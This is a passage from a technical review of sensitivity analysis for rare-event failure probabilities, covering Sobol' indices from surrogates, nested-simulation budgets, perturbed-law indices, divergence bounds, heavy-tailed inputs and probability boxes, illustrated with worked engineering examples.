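If each polynomial Ψₖ has variance 1, the variance of the sum is β₁² + β₂² + …, and the indices can be computed from the coefficients without further sampling. The first-order index of a parameter is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that contain only that parameter, divided by the total variance. The total-effect index includes every term that contains the parameter. The earlier example X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂ has this form with three coefficients of 1, so each variable has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total-effect index of 2/3.

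Their first test problem, which has ten distribution parameters, has an exact answer. The output is minus the sum of five independent normal inputs, divided by √5, and failure occurs when it exceeds 3. The inputs have means of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and variances of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, so the failure probability p is 3.69 in 100,000. Each parameter varies uniformly within 10% of its given value. A linear approximation to the exact formula gives ln p a standard deviation of about 0.4. Uncertainty in the mean of 5 accounts for about 30% of the variance of ln p, the mean of 4 for 19% and the variance of 10 for 16%.

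Merritt and colleagues first compared the surrogate with the standard sampling method for Sobol' indices, giving each 1,000 values of p from the exact formula. The standard method has to split these values among separate sets of draws for the different parameters, while the surrogate uses all 1,000 for every coefficient. Over 1,000 repetitions, the standard deviation of the largest total-effect index was about three times smaller with the surrogate. The advantage was smaller for less important parameters, and the two methods were comparable only for indices below 0.1.

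They then replaced the exact values with subset simulation estimates and varied the effort in each loop:

| Parameter draws | Samples per level of subset simulation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | any number | Indices do not approach the true values |
| 1,000 | 500 | Indices close to the true values |
| 10,000 | 100 | Correct ranking |
| 10,000 | 500 | Indices close to the true values |

With only 100 parameter draws, even exact values of p gave poor indices. A third-order polynomial in ten parameters has 286 coefficients, so the fit needs a penalty that pushes most of them towards zero. With 1,000 draws and 500 samples at each of about five levels, the analysis takes about 2.5 million runs. Plain Monte Carlo with a 10% error in each estimate would take 2.7 billion.

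The second test problem concerns groundwater flow, which matters for the long-term safety of nuclear waste repositories. A particle moves through a square of porous rock whose permeability varies randomly from place to place and is described by 126 normal variables. Failure means the particle takes longer than 4.5 time units to cross. The three unknown parameters are the horizontal and vertical distances over which permeability stays similar, and the overall spread of its logarithm. Each is again uncertain by 10%.

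Each estimate of p took about 5,000 runs of the flow model, and Merritt and colleagues used 1,000 estimates, about 5 million runs in all. They fitted a polynomial surrogate of order 5 with two very different penalties and got the same ranking of the parameters. A smaller analysis suggested that a few hundred parameter draws and a few hundred samples per level would have been enough. They had no exact indices for comparison, so these results are better evidence that the ranking is stable than that it is right. The method also assumes that the unknown parameters are independent, and they note that nobody has worked out how errors in the surrogate affect the indices.

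Reusing inner runs can reduce the cost further. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) reweights runs made at one parameter value to make estimates at others, and chooses where to run the model so that some parameter draws need no runs of their own. For a failure probability, failure samples at θ give the value at θ′ through

p(θ′) = p(θ) × E[f(X; θ′)/f(X; θ) | failure at θ].

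In the example with threshold 4.265, reweighting the samples to move the mean from 0 to 0.5 keeps 99% of the effective sample size, because all the failures lie close together and get similar weights. But if the means of ten inputs that hardly affect failure also move by half a standard deviation each, the weights vary so much that only 8% of the effective sample size is left. Reweighting also cannot reveal a failure region that the original samples missed.

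### Fitting the logarithm

Ehre and colleagues fit their surrogate to the logarithm of p(θ). Besides the advantages of the log scale given earlier, this keeps the estimated probability positive, which a polynomial fitted to p itself does not guarantee. They also use a second surrogate, for the engineering model, in the inner loop.

The inner surrogate can be global or local. A global surrogate covers all the inputs and parameters, and the number of model runs it needs does not depend on the number of parameter draws. A local surrogate covers only the varying inputs at a single parameter draw and is simpler to fit, but the analyst needs a new one for every draw. Ehre and colleagues recommend local surrogates for strongly nonlinear models, in which a global surrogate may be inaccurate where p(θ) is very small or very large.

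An early version, *Efficient estimation of variance-based reliability sensitivities in the presence of multi-uncertainty* (Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub, 2018), tested a roof-like truss with six random loads and four uncertain material and size properties. With 100 runs of the truss model, the errors in the two large indices were about 1% to 2%. The errors in the two small ones reached 40%, partly because the reference values were imprecise. Errors of that size in the small indices would hardly affect a decision about what to measure, because the estimates would still be close to zero.

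The later paper also treats the two parameters of the load distribution as unknown, each with a coefficient of variation of 20%. The truss fails when it sags by more than a set threshold, and the failure probability falls from 0.0062 at 14 centimetres to 0.00017 at 18, with 16 centimetres also tested. Ehre and colleagues used 200 model runs to build a global surrogate and 1,000 parameter draws, and repeated the analysis 20 times. The load parameters were the most important, and the ranking agreed with a reference calculation based on 800,000 separate reliability problems.

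The second example is the steel foundation of an offshore wind turbine, with 87 inputs, most of which describe how soil strength varies with depth. Global surrogates did badly. But only the sideways load still varies at any one parameter draw, so four model runs were enough to build a local surrogate, for a total of 8,000 runs over 2,000 draws. The rate at which soil strength increases with depth was the most important unknown at all three failure thresholds, and its lead grew as failure became rarer. The reference calculation took 48 hours on ten computing nodes for each threshold.

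Both examples used an inner calculation without random sampling, such as the first-order reliability method. Repeating it at the same parameter values would give the same answer, but that answer can be wrong. An error of the same percentage everywhere shifts ln p by a constant and leaves the indices unchanged. An error that varies with a parameter, for instance because the failure boundary curves more at some values than at others, changes that parameter's index.

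### Simulation noise that looks like input uncertainty

When the inner loop does use random sampling, its noise adds to the variation between parameter draws. Suppose the unknown parameters give ln p(θ) a standard deviation of 0.5, and each estimate of ln p has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The observed variance is then 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, of which the parameters account for only about 74% (0.25/0.34).

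Calculating indices directly from the noisy estimates causes two opposite errors. Each first-order index is 74% of its true value, because the noise inflates the denominator. Total-effect indices are too high, because the standard method changes one parameter, estimates ln p again, and attributes the whole difference to that parameter. A parameter with no effect gets a total effect of 0.09/0.34, or about 0.26. The analyst may then mistake the gap that noise creates between the two indices for strong interaction between the parameters.

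One remedy is to subtract the noise, as *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) does for a model of infection. It measures the variance between individual runs at fixed parameters, divides it by the number of runs, averages over the parameter draws and subtracts the result from the observed variance. Another remedy is to make two independent estimates at each parameter draw. Their errors are unrelated, so their covariance is the variance due to the parameters alone.

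Fitting a surrogate also removes most of the noise, provided there are many more parameter draws than coefficients. An ordinary least-squares fit with m coefficients and K draws keeps about m/K of the noise variance. For 286 coefficients, this is 29% with 1,000 draws, before any penalty reduces it, and 3% with 10,000. This noise reduction helps explain why Merritt and colleagues could use such rough estimates. With 500 samples per level in their first problem, each estimate has a coefficient of variation of about 55% by Beck and Zuev's error formula, more than the roughly 40% that the parameters themselves contribute.

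### Dividing the runs between the loops

With a fixed budget of T runs, more parameter draws mean fewer runs at each one. *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (2022) describes this as a trade-off between explorations and repetitions. The best way to divide the budget depends on whether the analyst corrects for noise.

Let K be the number of parameter draws and n the number of runs at each, so that T = Kn. Write σ² for the true variance of ln p(θ) and v/n for the noise variance of each estimate. Without a correction, the estimate of σ² is too high by v/n. If ln p(θ) is roughly normal, the estimate also has a sampling variance of about 2σ⁴/K, which equals 2σ⁴n/T. The mean squared error is therefore

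v²/n² + 2σ⁴n/T.

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives n³ = v²T/σ⁴. The number of runs per draw, n, should therefore grow as the cube root of the budget T, and the number of draws should grow as T^(2/3).

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, derive the same powers for the part of the variance that a chosen group of inputs explains. The smaller this index is, the more of the budget should go to runs per draw rather than to more draws, because noise could easily obscure a small index. Since the index is unknown in advance, they estimate it from a pilot analysis and find that a tenth of the budget is enough.

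With a correction for noise, the answer is different. Suppose the analyst divides the n runs at each draw into two independent halves and takes the covariance of the two estimates. Each half has a noise variance of 2v/n, and for roughly normal estimates the covariance has a variance of

[(σ² + 2v/n)² + σ⁴]/K = (2σ⁴n + 4vσ² + 4v²/n)/T.

This is smallest when n = √2 v/σ², which does not depend on the budget, so an analyst with more computing time should use the extra time only for new parameter draws.

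For example, take a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and σ = 0.5. Beck and Zuev's formula for subset simulation gives v = 36 × 5² = 900. With a budget of 10 million runs, the best divisions are:

| Method | Runs per draw | Parameter draws | Typical error in σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51,000 | 200 | 12% |
| Two independent halves | 5,100 | 2,000 | 6% |

The correction halves the error for the same computing budget T, and its advantage grows with T. Zhang and Chen show that the mean squared error falls in proportion to T^(−2/3) for the uncorrected method and to T^(−1) for methods that multiply paired outputs.

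An analyst who works with ln p should use somewhat more runs per draw than the formula gives. If an inner estimate of p has a coefficient of variation δ, its logarithm is too low by about δ²/2 on average. With the half-size estimates in the table, δ is about 0.6 and the bias is about 0.18. A constant bias has no effect on the indices, but rare-event estimates usually have larger relative errors where p(θ) is smaller, so the bias exaggerates the differences between parameter values. Plain Monte Carlo in the inner loop can also return zero failures, in which case the estimate of p is zero and its logarithm is undefined.

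### Redundant parts that share an unknown failure rate

The NRC guide's earlier warning about identical pumps also applies to the two-level method. The outer loop must draw a shared unknown once and use that value for every part that depends on it. Suppose a system fails only if both of its pumps fail, and each pump has the same failure probability q, which is lognormal with mean 0.01 and a log standard deviation of 0.8.

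The average of q² is then exp(0.8²), or about 1.9, times the square of the average of q, so the probability that both pumps fail is 1.9 in 10,000. Drawing q separately for each pump would give 1 in 10,000. This leaves out the fact that one pump's failure is evidence that this model of pump is unreliable, which raises the probability that the second fails from 0.01 to 0.019.

The error grows quickly with the number of redundant parts. For r identical parts that must all fail, the correct failure probability is exp(r(r − 1)σ²/2) times the value from separate draws, where σ is the log standard deviation of q. With σ = 0.8, this factor is 6.8 for three parts and 47 for four. Separate draws therefore exaggerate the benefit of adding another identical part.

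Shared draws can also change the ranking of the unknown parameters. Suppose the system fails only if a containment fails as well as both pumps, and the containment's unknown failure probability has a log standard deviation of 1.2. The logarithm of the system's failure probability is the sum of the logarithms for the two pumps and the containment. With separate draws, the variances are 0.64, 0.64 and 1.44, so the containment accounts for 53% of the total and appears to be the best thing to study. With a shared draw, the pumps contribute 2 ln q, where q is their common failure probability. This term has a variance of 4 × 0.64 = 2.56, so the pumps' failure probability accounts for 64% and the containment for 36%. One testing programme on this model of pump would then remove the larger uncertainty.

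Fault-tree measures have the same weakness if an analyst reads them one part at a time. In the cooling system above, each pump has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 0.80, so a 10% increase in one pump's failure probability alone raises the system's by 8%. But if both pumps share the same failure probability, new evidence that raises it by 10% applies to both, and the system's failure probability rises by 17%.

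It is easy to draw values separately by mistake when software assigns each component its own parameter. Parts may also share only some of their uncertainty, such as when two pumps come from the same factory but work in different conditions. If the logarithms of their failure probabilities are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the factor for two pumps is exp(ρσ²). With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8, the factor is about 1.4, and the probability that both pumps fail is about 1.4 in 10,000.

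## Testing whether an assumed distribution or its tail is wrong

An analyst who ranks the unknown parameters assumes that the chosen family of distributions, such as the normal, is correct and that only its parameter values are unknown. The family may also be wrong, especially in the tail, where there are few measurements to check it against. The simplest test is to change one assumed distribution and see how much the failure probability changes.

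### Perturbed-law indices

Raising the mean of an input Xᵢ by a set amount does not fix its new density, because many densities have the same mean. Lemaître and colleagues choose the one closest to the original density fᵢ, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL(g, f) = ∫ g(x) ln(g(x)/f(x)) dx,

which is zero when the two densities are identical and grows as g moves away from f. The closest density has a simple form:

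fᵢδ(x) = fᵢ(x) exp(λx) / E[exp(λXᵢ)],

with λ set to give the required mean. A normal distribution keeps its shape and spread and simply slides along. A uniform distribution keeps its range but piles up against one end. To change the variance instead, the analyst adds a term in x² to the exponent.

The reweighting formula from the previous section then gives the new failure probability pᵢδ as p times the average of fᵢδ(Xᵢ)/fᵢ(Xᵢ) over the failure samples, which requires no new model runs. The perturbed-law index is pᵢδ/p − 1 if the probability rises and 1 − p/pᵢδ if it falls, so doubling the probability gives 1 and halving it gives −1.

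In the first test by Lemaître and colleagues, four independent standard normal inputs lead to failure when X₁ − 6X₂ + 4X₃ exceeds 16. The fourth input has no effect. The failure probability is 0.014, and the exact results of moving each mean by one standard deviation are:

| Input | Probability, mean raised | Index | Probability, mean lowered | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.020 | 0.41 | 0.0098 | −0.43 |
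| X₂ | 0.0013 | −10 | 0.085 | 5.1 |
| X₃ | 0.050 | 2.6 | 0.0030 | −3.7 |
| X₄ | 0.014 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |

Lemaître and colleagues estimated these indices from a single set of 100,000 runs. That was enough to separate X₂ and X₃ clearly, but the confidence intervals for X₁ and the irrelevant X₄ overlapped until the shift passed 0.6.

Unlike a Sobol' index, a perturbed-law index has a sign, so it also shows which errors in the assumed distribution would make the estimated failure probability too low. In another test, with a failure probability of 0.006 and six separate failure regions, the total-effect indices of the three inputs were 0.82, 0.68 and 0.93, which hardly distinguishes them. Shifting the means was more informative. A large increase in the mean of X₁ almost eliminated failure, while a large shift in the mean of X₃ in either direction made failure about ten times as likely.

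### When a few runs carry the weight

Reweighting works only if the original runs include enough failures of the kind that the new distribution would produce. The effective sample size, introduced with importance sampling, measures this. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 failed beams from the running example, with its mean strength of 50, and reweights them to lower mean strengths:

| New mean strength | True failure probability | Effective sample size |
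|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.032 | 780 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 260 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 12 |

With a mean of 20, the beams that fail have an average strength of about 12.6. Few of the original failures were that weak, and those few get nearly all the weight. The effective sample size can be misleading here because the analyst calculates it from the same draws. If the draws that should have the most weight are missing, the remaining weights may look even. A change this large makes failure common, so a few hundred fresh runs would be enough to estimate its probability.

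A low effective sample size does not show that an input matters. Raising the mean load by one standard deviation reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 420, while the equivalent change in strength reduces it to 780. The failed beams have similar strengths, so changing the strength distribution gives them similar weights. Their loads are more spread out, so changing the load distribution gives them more uneven weights.

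Reweighting in the other direction can produce results that look far more precise than they are. In the test with six failure regions, Lemaître and colleagues report an index of about −7 × 10¹¹ for raising the mean of X₁ by 3, which implies a failure probability of about 1 in 10¹⁴. Their sample contained 614 failures, all with negative X₁, and the estimate depends on the few closest to zero, so it is safe to conclude only that failure becomes very unlikely.

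Lemaître and colleagues give two conditions for the method to work, one of which is that the squared weights must have a finite average. For a normal input, the new variance must therefore be less than twice the old one. Their first test raised the input variance from 1 to as much as 3. When the input variance is 2 or more, the estimate has infinite variance, so its confidence intervals are unreliable.

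Reweighting also requires the new distribution to stay within the range of the old one. This is a serious limitation when experts have supplied only lower and upper bounds. In *Sensitivity Analysis Using Perturbed-Law Based Indices for Quantiles*, Sueur, Iooss and Delage (2017) studied a temperature peak in a power plant's hydraulic system, using nine uncertain physical constants and 1,000 model runs. They had no data on the constants, only expert bounds, so they assumed uniform distributions and tested shifts in the means. Shifting the mean of the most influential constant raised the 95th percentile of the peak by at most 4%. But reweighting could not show what would happen if a true value lay outside its bounds. Sueur and colleagues also had numerical problems when a shifted mean came close to a bound.

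### Whether equal changes are comparable

A ranking by perturbed-law indices depends on what counts as the same change to different inputs. Equal percentage changes in the means aren't comparable. Lemaître and colleagues give the example of two normal inputs with variance 1 and means of 1 and 10,000. Increasing each mean by 10% shifts the first input by a tenth of a standard deviation and the second by a thousand.

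One test on a flood model with a failure probability of 0.00086 moved each input's mean by up to one standard deviation. The river's flow rate and the friction coefficient of its bed had effects of similar size, and the two riverbed levels had almost none. The first-order reliability method had ranked friction well above flow, with importance factors of 0.73 and 0.25.

*Reliability sensitivity analysis based on probability distribution perturbation* (Sergienko, Lemaître and colleagues, 2013) changes every input's distribution by the same Kullback-Leibler divergence. For normal inputs, this is equivalent to shifting every mean by the same number of standard deviations, because a shift of k standard deviations always has a divergence of k²/2. The equivalence fails for bounded inputs. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations has a divergence of 1.13 for a normal input but 1.70 for a uniform one, because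 the shifted distribution is concentrated near the bound.

They applied this to a model of underground carbon dioxide storage, in which the probability of exceeding the rock's fracture pressure was 0.000226. The porosity of the reservoir had the largest effect when they raised the input means, but the two permeability inputs had the largest effect when they lowered them. This reversal is partly due to their index, (pᵢδ − p)/p, which has no upper limit but can't fall below −1. An input can therefore easily appear more important when the change in its mean increases the failure probability, as happens when porosity is raised or permeability is lowered. The index by Lemaître and colleagues avoids this problem by giving a doubling and a halving of the probability the same magnitude.

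Two changes can have the same divergence without being equally plausible. Shifting each input by one standard deviation makes the beam's strength look far more important than its load, but in the earlier case with 2,500 strength tests and only four load records, the mean load was by far the larger source of uncertainty. Equal changes are a reasonable default when the quality of the evidence is unknown. Otherwise, the size of each change should reflect that quality.

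The closest-density rule is also poorly suited to testing tails. It requires E[exp(λX)] to be finite, but for a lognormal input this is infinite for every positive λ. The rule then has no solution for a higher mean, because moving a tiny probability far enough into the upper tail raises the mean while barely increasing the divergence. Sergienko and colleagues shift the mean of the logarithm instead.

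Lemaître and colleagues suggest a future version of their method that changes the weight of a tail, for example by doubling the probability beyond the 95th percentile. The density closest to the original that meets this condition is twice as high everywhere beyond that point, so the tail keeps its shape and any failure that occurs only there becomes exactly twice as likely. An error in the tail's shape can change the failure probability far more. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5% and 4.265 with probability 1 in 100,000. Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but its tails follow a power law. A variable with this distribution, scaled to the same standard deviation, exceeds 1.645 with probability 4.0% and 4.265 with probability 190 in 100,000.

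### Bounds over all nearby distributions

Instead of trying particular changes, an analyst can look for the highest failure probability under any distribution within a set divergence D of the assumed one. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the worst case raises the density by one factor throughout the failure region and lowers it by another everywhere else. Raising the failure probability from p to q in this way has a divergence of

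q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

so the bound is the value of q at which this equals D. The divergence is small because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio. A huge ratio on a rare event adds little to that average. Even making failure certain has a divergence of only −ln p, which is 11.5 when p is 1 in 100,000. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, point out that the upper bound becomes trivial once the divergence exceeds this value.

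They use Rényi divergences, which give large density ratios more weight. With g as the alternative density and f as the assumed one, the divergence of order a is

Rₐ = ln E_f[(g(X)/f(X))ᵃ] / (a(a − 1)),

and it approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence as a approaches 1. For any order above 1, the failure probability under g is at most

p exp((a − 1)Rₐ − (ln p)/a).

The analyst can use whichever order a gives the lowest bound. If Rₐ is at most D at the best order, a = √(−ln p / D), the bound is p exp(2√(−D ln p) − D).

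A normal distribution with its mean shifted by k standard deviations has a divergence of k²/2 at every order, which allows a direct comparison. These are failure probabilities per 100,000, starting from 1:

| D | Normal with shifted mean | Rényi bound | Kullback-Leibler bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 230 |
| 0.125 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 74 | 6,400 |

The first row corresponds to a shift of 0.14 standard deviations, which is one standard error after 50 measurements. Even for this small error, the Kullback-Leibler bound is over 200 times the original estimate. The bound can be looser still if the analyst sets one limit for all the inputs together, because the inputs may then be dependent in the worst case. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, cite a proof that such dependence can give a sum of inputs a much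 heavier tail than it has under the original model.

The same approach bounds the derivative of ln p with respect to a parameter. For the mean of a standard normal variable and a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the derivative is 4.5 and the bound by Dupuis and colleagues is 4.8. The standard Cramér-Rao inequality gives a bound of 316, because that bound grows as 1/√p. The bound by Dupuis and colleagues requires no rare-event simulation and holds for every event at least as probable as the chosen limit. An analyst can therefore use it to discard unimportant parameters before simulating any failures.

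The tighter Rényi bound assumes more about the tail. The t-distribution above has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.084 from the normal, but its Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1, so any finite limit on the Rényi divergence at those orders excludes it. The Kullback-Leibler bound is too loose if the analyst has good reason to rule out heavy tails. Otherwise, part of its looseness is warranted, because a distribution with that small a Kullback-Leibler divergence from the normal can make failure 190 times as likely.

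### Tails that end where the data end

Analysts often avoid choosing a distribution family by drawing inputs directly from the measurements, but this cuts off the tail at the largest measured value. Huang and colleagues studied how much this matters when failure means that the sum of n independent, identically distributed inputs exceeds a high threshold. The effect depends on whether the inputs have light tails, which fall off at least as fast as an exponential, or heavy tails, which fall off more slowly.

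A system that fails when the sum of ten exponentially distributed inputs with mean 1 exceeds 29.5 has a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. Failure usually comes from many moderately high inputs, averaging about 3, because this is far more probable than one enormous input. About 5% of all measurements are above 3, so a thousand measurements already include about 50 values as high as those that typically lead to failure.

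Now suppose that each of the ten inputs exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5), for x above 1. The sum is then most likely to reach a very high threshold because one input is very large while the other nine are near their usual values. For a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, that input has to be about 250, and only about one measurement in a million exceeds 250. The largest of 100,000 measurements is typically around 100. About 90% of data sets with 100,000 measurements contain no value above 250 and give an estimate of the failure probability that is far too close to zero. Most of the others contain one such value, which makes the estimate about ten times too high.

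Huang and colleagues proved three results about what happens as n grows:

- With power-law tails and finite variance, a cut-off somewhat below the distance between the threshold and the expected sum makes the estimate miss essentially the whole failure probability. The ratio of the estimate to the true value tends to zero.
- With the same tails, the relative error vanishes if the cut-off grows faster than that distance, by any power above 1.
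- With light tails and a threshold proportional to n, the relative error vanishes even if the cut-off grows only as the logarithm of n.

Their rough guide for heavy tails is to have well over n/p measurements, which is more than a million in the example. That many measurements would make 1/p complete sums, which would include one failure on average. With heavy tails, then, drawing from the measurements has little advantage over waiting for a failure. For ten exponential inputs and the same failure probability, their approximate formula gives only about 330 measurements.

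Their experiments support this. For a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000, they cut off the highest 0.1% of each input's distribution. When the inputs followed t-distributions with 2.5 or 4 degrees of freedom, the estimate missed nearly all of that probability. They then tested sums of ten inputs drawn from simulated data sets. With light tails, 1,000 measurements gave usable estimates, and a million gave errors mostly within 20%. With power-law tails, 100,000 measurements still gave estimates that were far too low, and a million did about as well as 1,000 with light tails.

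Distributions without power-law tails can also cause underestimates. In sums of 50 inputs, lognormal inputs gave worse underestimates than inputs from a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, even though the lognormal tail eventually becomes lighter than the t-distribution's. Risk analysts often use lognormal distributions, so this case may be the most important in practice.

### Why the bootstrap gives false confidence

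The bootstrap is a standard way to measure the uncertainty in an estimate. The analyst draws a new data set of the same size from the measurements, with replacement, and recalculates the failure probability. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Huang and colleagues tested how often such intervals contained a true probability of about 1 in 100,000.

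With normal inputs, the intervals contained the true probability more than 90% of the time even with 100 measurements, although they were then about 10,000 times as wide as the probability itself. With inputs from a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, they contained it far too rarely until there were 10 million measurements. No resampled data set can include a value larger than the largest measurement, so if the data contain no large jump, neither does any resampled set, and the interval is narrow and excludes the true probability.

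Extreme value theory offers a way to extend the tail beyond the data. It shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the excess over a high cut-off approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution, whose shape parameter is positive for power-law tails. Huang and colleagues fitted this distribution by maximum likelihood to the top part of each resampled data set, for a failure probability of 5.7 in 100 million. The success of the method depended on how much of the data they used:

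| Measurements | Intervals containing the true value, fit to the top 5% |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% |

More data made the results worse because the generalized Pareto distribution only approximates the true tail, and a larger sample narrows the interval around a slightly wrong answer. Fitting only the top 0.5% of measurements kept coverage between 87% and 97%, but with 10,000 measurements the average interval was about 1,000 times as wide as the failure probability. Each coverage figure is approximate because it comes from 30 repetitions.

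Detecting a heavy tail is easier than measuring its effect. Huang and colleagues estimated the shape parameter using between 10,000 and 100,000 measurements and treated a positive value as a warning of a heavy tail. The moment estimator classified every distribution they tried correctly, but the Pickands estimator mistook a t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom for a light-tailed one. Neither could reliably rank the heavy tails by severity. If the warning appears and the analyst can't collect more than n/p measurements, Huang and colleagues advise deciding with the knowledge that the estimated failure probability may be much too low.

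### How far the Sobol' indices themselves move

An error in the assumed distributions can also change which inputs appear important. For the beam with normal inputs, the first-order indices of the failure indicator were 0.40 for strength and 0.006 for load. If the inputs are lognormal with the same means and standard deviations, both indices are 0.04, because failure then depends on the ratio of load to strength and the logarithms of load and strength have equal variance. An analyst with too few measurements to distinguish the normal shape from the lognormal therefore can't tell whether strength matters far more than load or the two matter equally.

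Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, search for such changes automatically. They calculate the derivative of an index with respect to each input's density, find the small change in the densities that changes the index most, and reweight the existing runs to get all the indices under the changed distributions. To limit the error from reweighting, they accept a change only if it raises the standard deviation of the estimates by at most half. They recommend starting from distributions that cover a wide interval, which also avoids bounds that are too narrow.

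Hart and Gremaud applied the method to a model of contaminant spread with nine independent inputs, each varying uniformly within 30% of a nominal value. Source strength had the largest total-effect index but fell to fifth place under one accepted change in the distributions. Three other inputs had little influence under every change, so an analyst could safely treat them as unimportant. They tested only ordinary model outputs. The indices of a failure indicator are likely to be more sensitive to such changes because they depend on the tails.

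Their companion paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), changes the joint density instead, so the inputs may become dependent. Dependence often lowers all the total-effect indices without changing the ranking of the inputs, so the paper also tracks each index's share of their sum.

The method can also give false reassurance. In a simple model of atmospheric convection with six uniform inputs, the indices of the two leading inputs changed substantially. When Hart and Gremaud gave one unimportant input a skewed distribution instead, all the indices appeared robust. The algorithm divides the input space into blocks and limits the change in each block according to the lowest density there. Every block now included a region where the skewed density was almost zero, so the algorithm could make only tiny changes.

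## Using bounds when no single distribution can be defended

Sometimes the analyst has no starting distribution to perturb. An expert may be willing to say only that a failure rate lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The analyst can then carry the two limits through the calculation and report a lower and an upper failure probability.

### What a uniform distribution adds to an interval

A common alternative is to assume a uniform distribution over the interval because it seems to favour no value, but the result depends on whether the distribution is uniform over the rate or over its logarithm. For the failure rate above, a uniform distribution over the rate gives a 91% chance that it exceeds 1 in 1,000 and a mean of 0.0051. A uniform distribution over the logarithm gives a 50% chance and a mean of 0.0021. The expert said nothing to help choose between the two.

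The information added by assumptions builds up as inputs combine. If ten inputs each lie between 0 and 1, their sum can be anything from 0 to 10. If we also assume that they are uniform and independent, the sum exceeds 9 with probability 1/10!, or about 1 in 3.6 million. This probability comes entirely from the two assumptions. Iskandar (2021), in *Probability Bound Analysis*, found a similar effect in a model of patients moving between four health states. When only the limits of two transition rates were available, assuming uniform distributions concentrated the results at the low end of their possible range.

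### Free and parametric probability boxes

A cumulative distribution function F(x) gives the probability that an input is at most x. A probability box is a lower and an upper curve between which the unknown F lies. If the analyst has only a minimum and a maximum, the box is a rectangle, and each further fact makes it narrower. For an input between 0 and 10, Iskandar's formulas give these limits on the chance of exceeding 5:

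| Known facts | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum and maximum | 0 | 100% |
| Also a mean of 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Also a standard deviation of 1 | 0 | 5.9% |

A free probability box allows every distribution between its two bounding curves, while a parametric one allows only members of a chosen family, such as the normal, with parameters inside stated intervals.

The earlier system fails when a normal input with standard deviation 1 is above 4.265 or below −4.265. If the input's mean could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5, the failure probability within a parametric box is lowest when the mean is 0 and highest when it is −0.5 or 0.5.

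A free box with the same two curves also allows a distribution that is as heavy as possible in both tails at once, or as light as possible in both. No normal distribution with standard deviation 1 can do this. The failure probabilities per 100,000 are:

| Box | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| Free | 0.19 | 16.7 |

If only values above 4.265 caused failure, the two boxes would give the same range, from 0.09 to 8.3.

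Analysts can also build boxes from expert judgments. Schöbi and Sudret (2016), in *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions*, describe a method for experts who each give an interval. Suppose four equally credible experts give 1 to 3, 2 to 5, 4 to 8 and 6 to 9. The last interval lies wholly above 5.5 and the third lies partly above it, so the chance of exceeding 5.5 is between 25% and 50%. This treats the experts' disagreement as real variability, which would be wrong if they were disagreeing about one fixed number. If each expert supplies a whole distribution, the method uses the highest and lowest of their curves at each point as the bounds, so one eccentric expert can make the box much wider.

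### Computing the two failure probabilities

Schöbi and Sudret (2017), in *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models*, use a different method for each kind of box. For free boxes with independent inputs, the calculation is:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each input, and find where the upper and lower curves reach that height. This gives an interval of values for each input.
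2. Search all combinations of values in those intervals for the smallest and the largest safety margin.
3. Count the draw towards the upper failure probability if any combination fails, and towards the lower one only if every combination fails.

Each search could take many model runs, so they fit a surrogate model to the failure boundary and search that instead. They then fit two more surrogates, one to the smallest margins and one to the largest.

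For parametric boxes, an analyst can search for the parameter values θ that minimise and maximise the conditional failure probability p(θ), using a surrogate of p(θ) to choose which values to try next. Changing θ does not move the failure boundary, so the analyst can reuse the model runs from earlier values.

One test problem was an oscillator, a mass on two springs that receives a brief push and fails if it moves too far. The average force, the duration of the push and the average displacement at which a spring yields were all uncertain within intervals. These were the results:

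| Box | Lower | Upper | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 0.0024 | 0.0090 | 197 |
| Free | 0.0007 | 0.016 | 132 |

The free box gives a wider range for the same reason as before. The force can push in either direction, and a free box allows it to be unusually strong in both.

Random sampling of the parameters can badly understate the range of failure probabilities. Another test used a truss with seven loads, each with an uncertain mean and standard deviation. Hurtado had earlier sampled these parameters at random and found failure probabilities from 0.0032 to 0.024. Schöbi and Sudret used optimisation instead and found a range from 0.00025 to 0.076. The extremes occur when all 14 parameters are at the same end of their intervals, and random draws hardly ever come close to that.

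### Sobol' indices that become intervals

If the distribution parameters are known only within intervals, each Sobol' index also has a range. Schöbi and Sudret (2017), in *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)*, define this range by the index's lowest and highest values over all allowed parameters. To reduce the computation needed to find these values, they fit one polynomial surrogate as a function of both the inputs and the parameters. The model's output depends only on the inputs, so a single run can provide training points for many parameter values.

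Their simplest example is the product Y = X₁X₂, where both inputs are normal, with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 0.5 and 1. The first-order index of X₁ is

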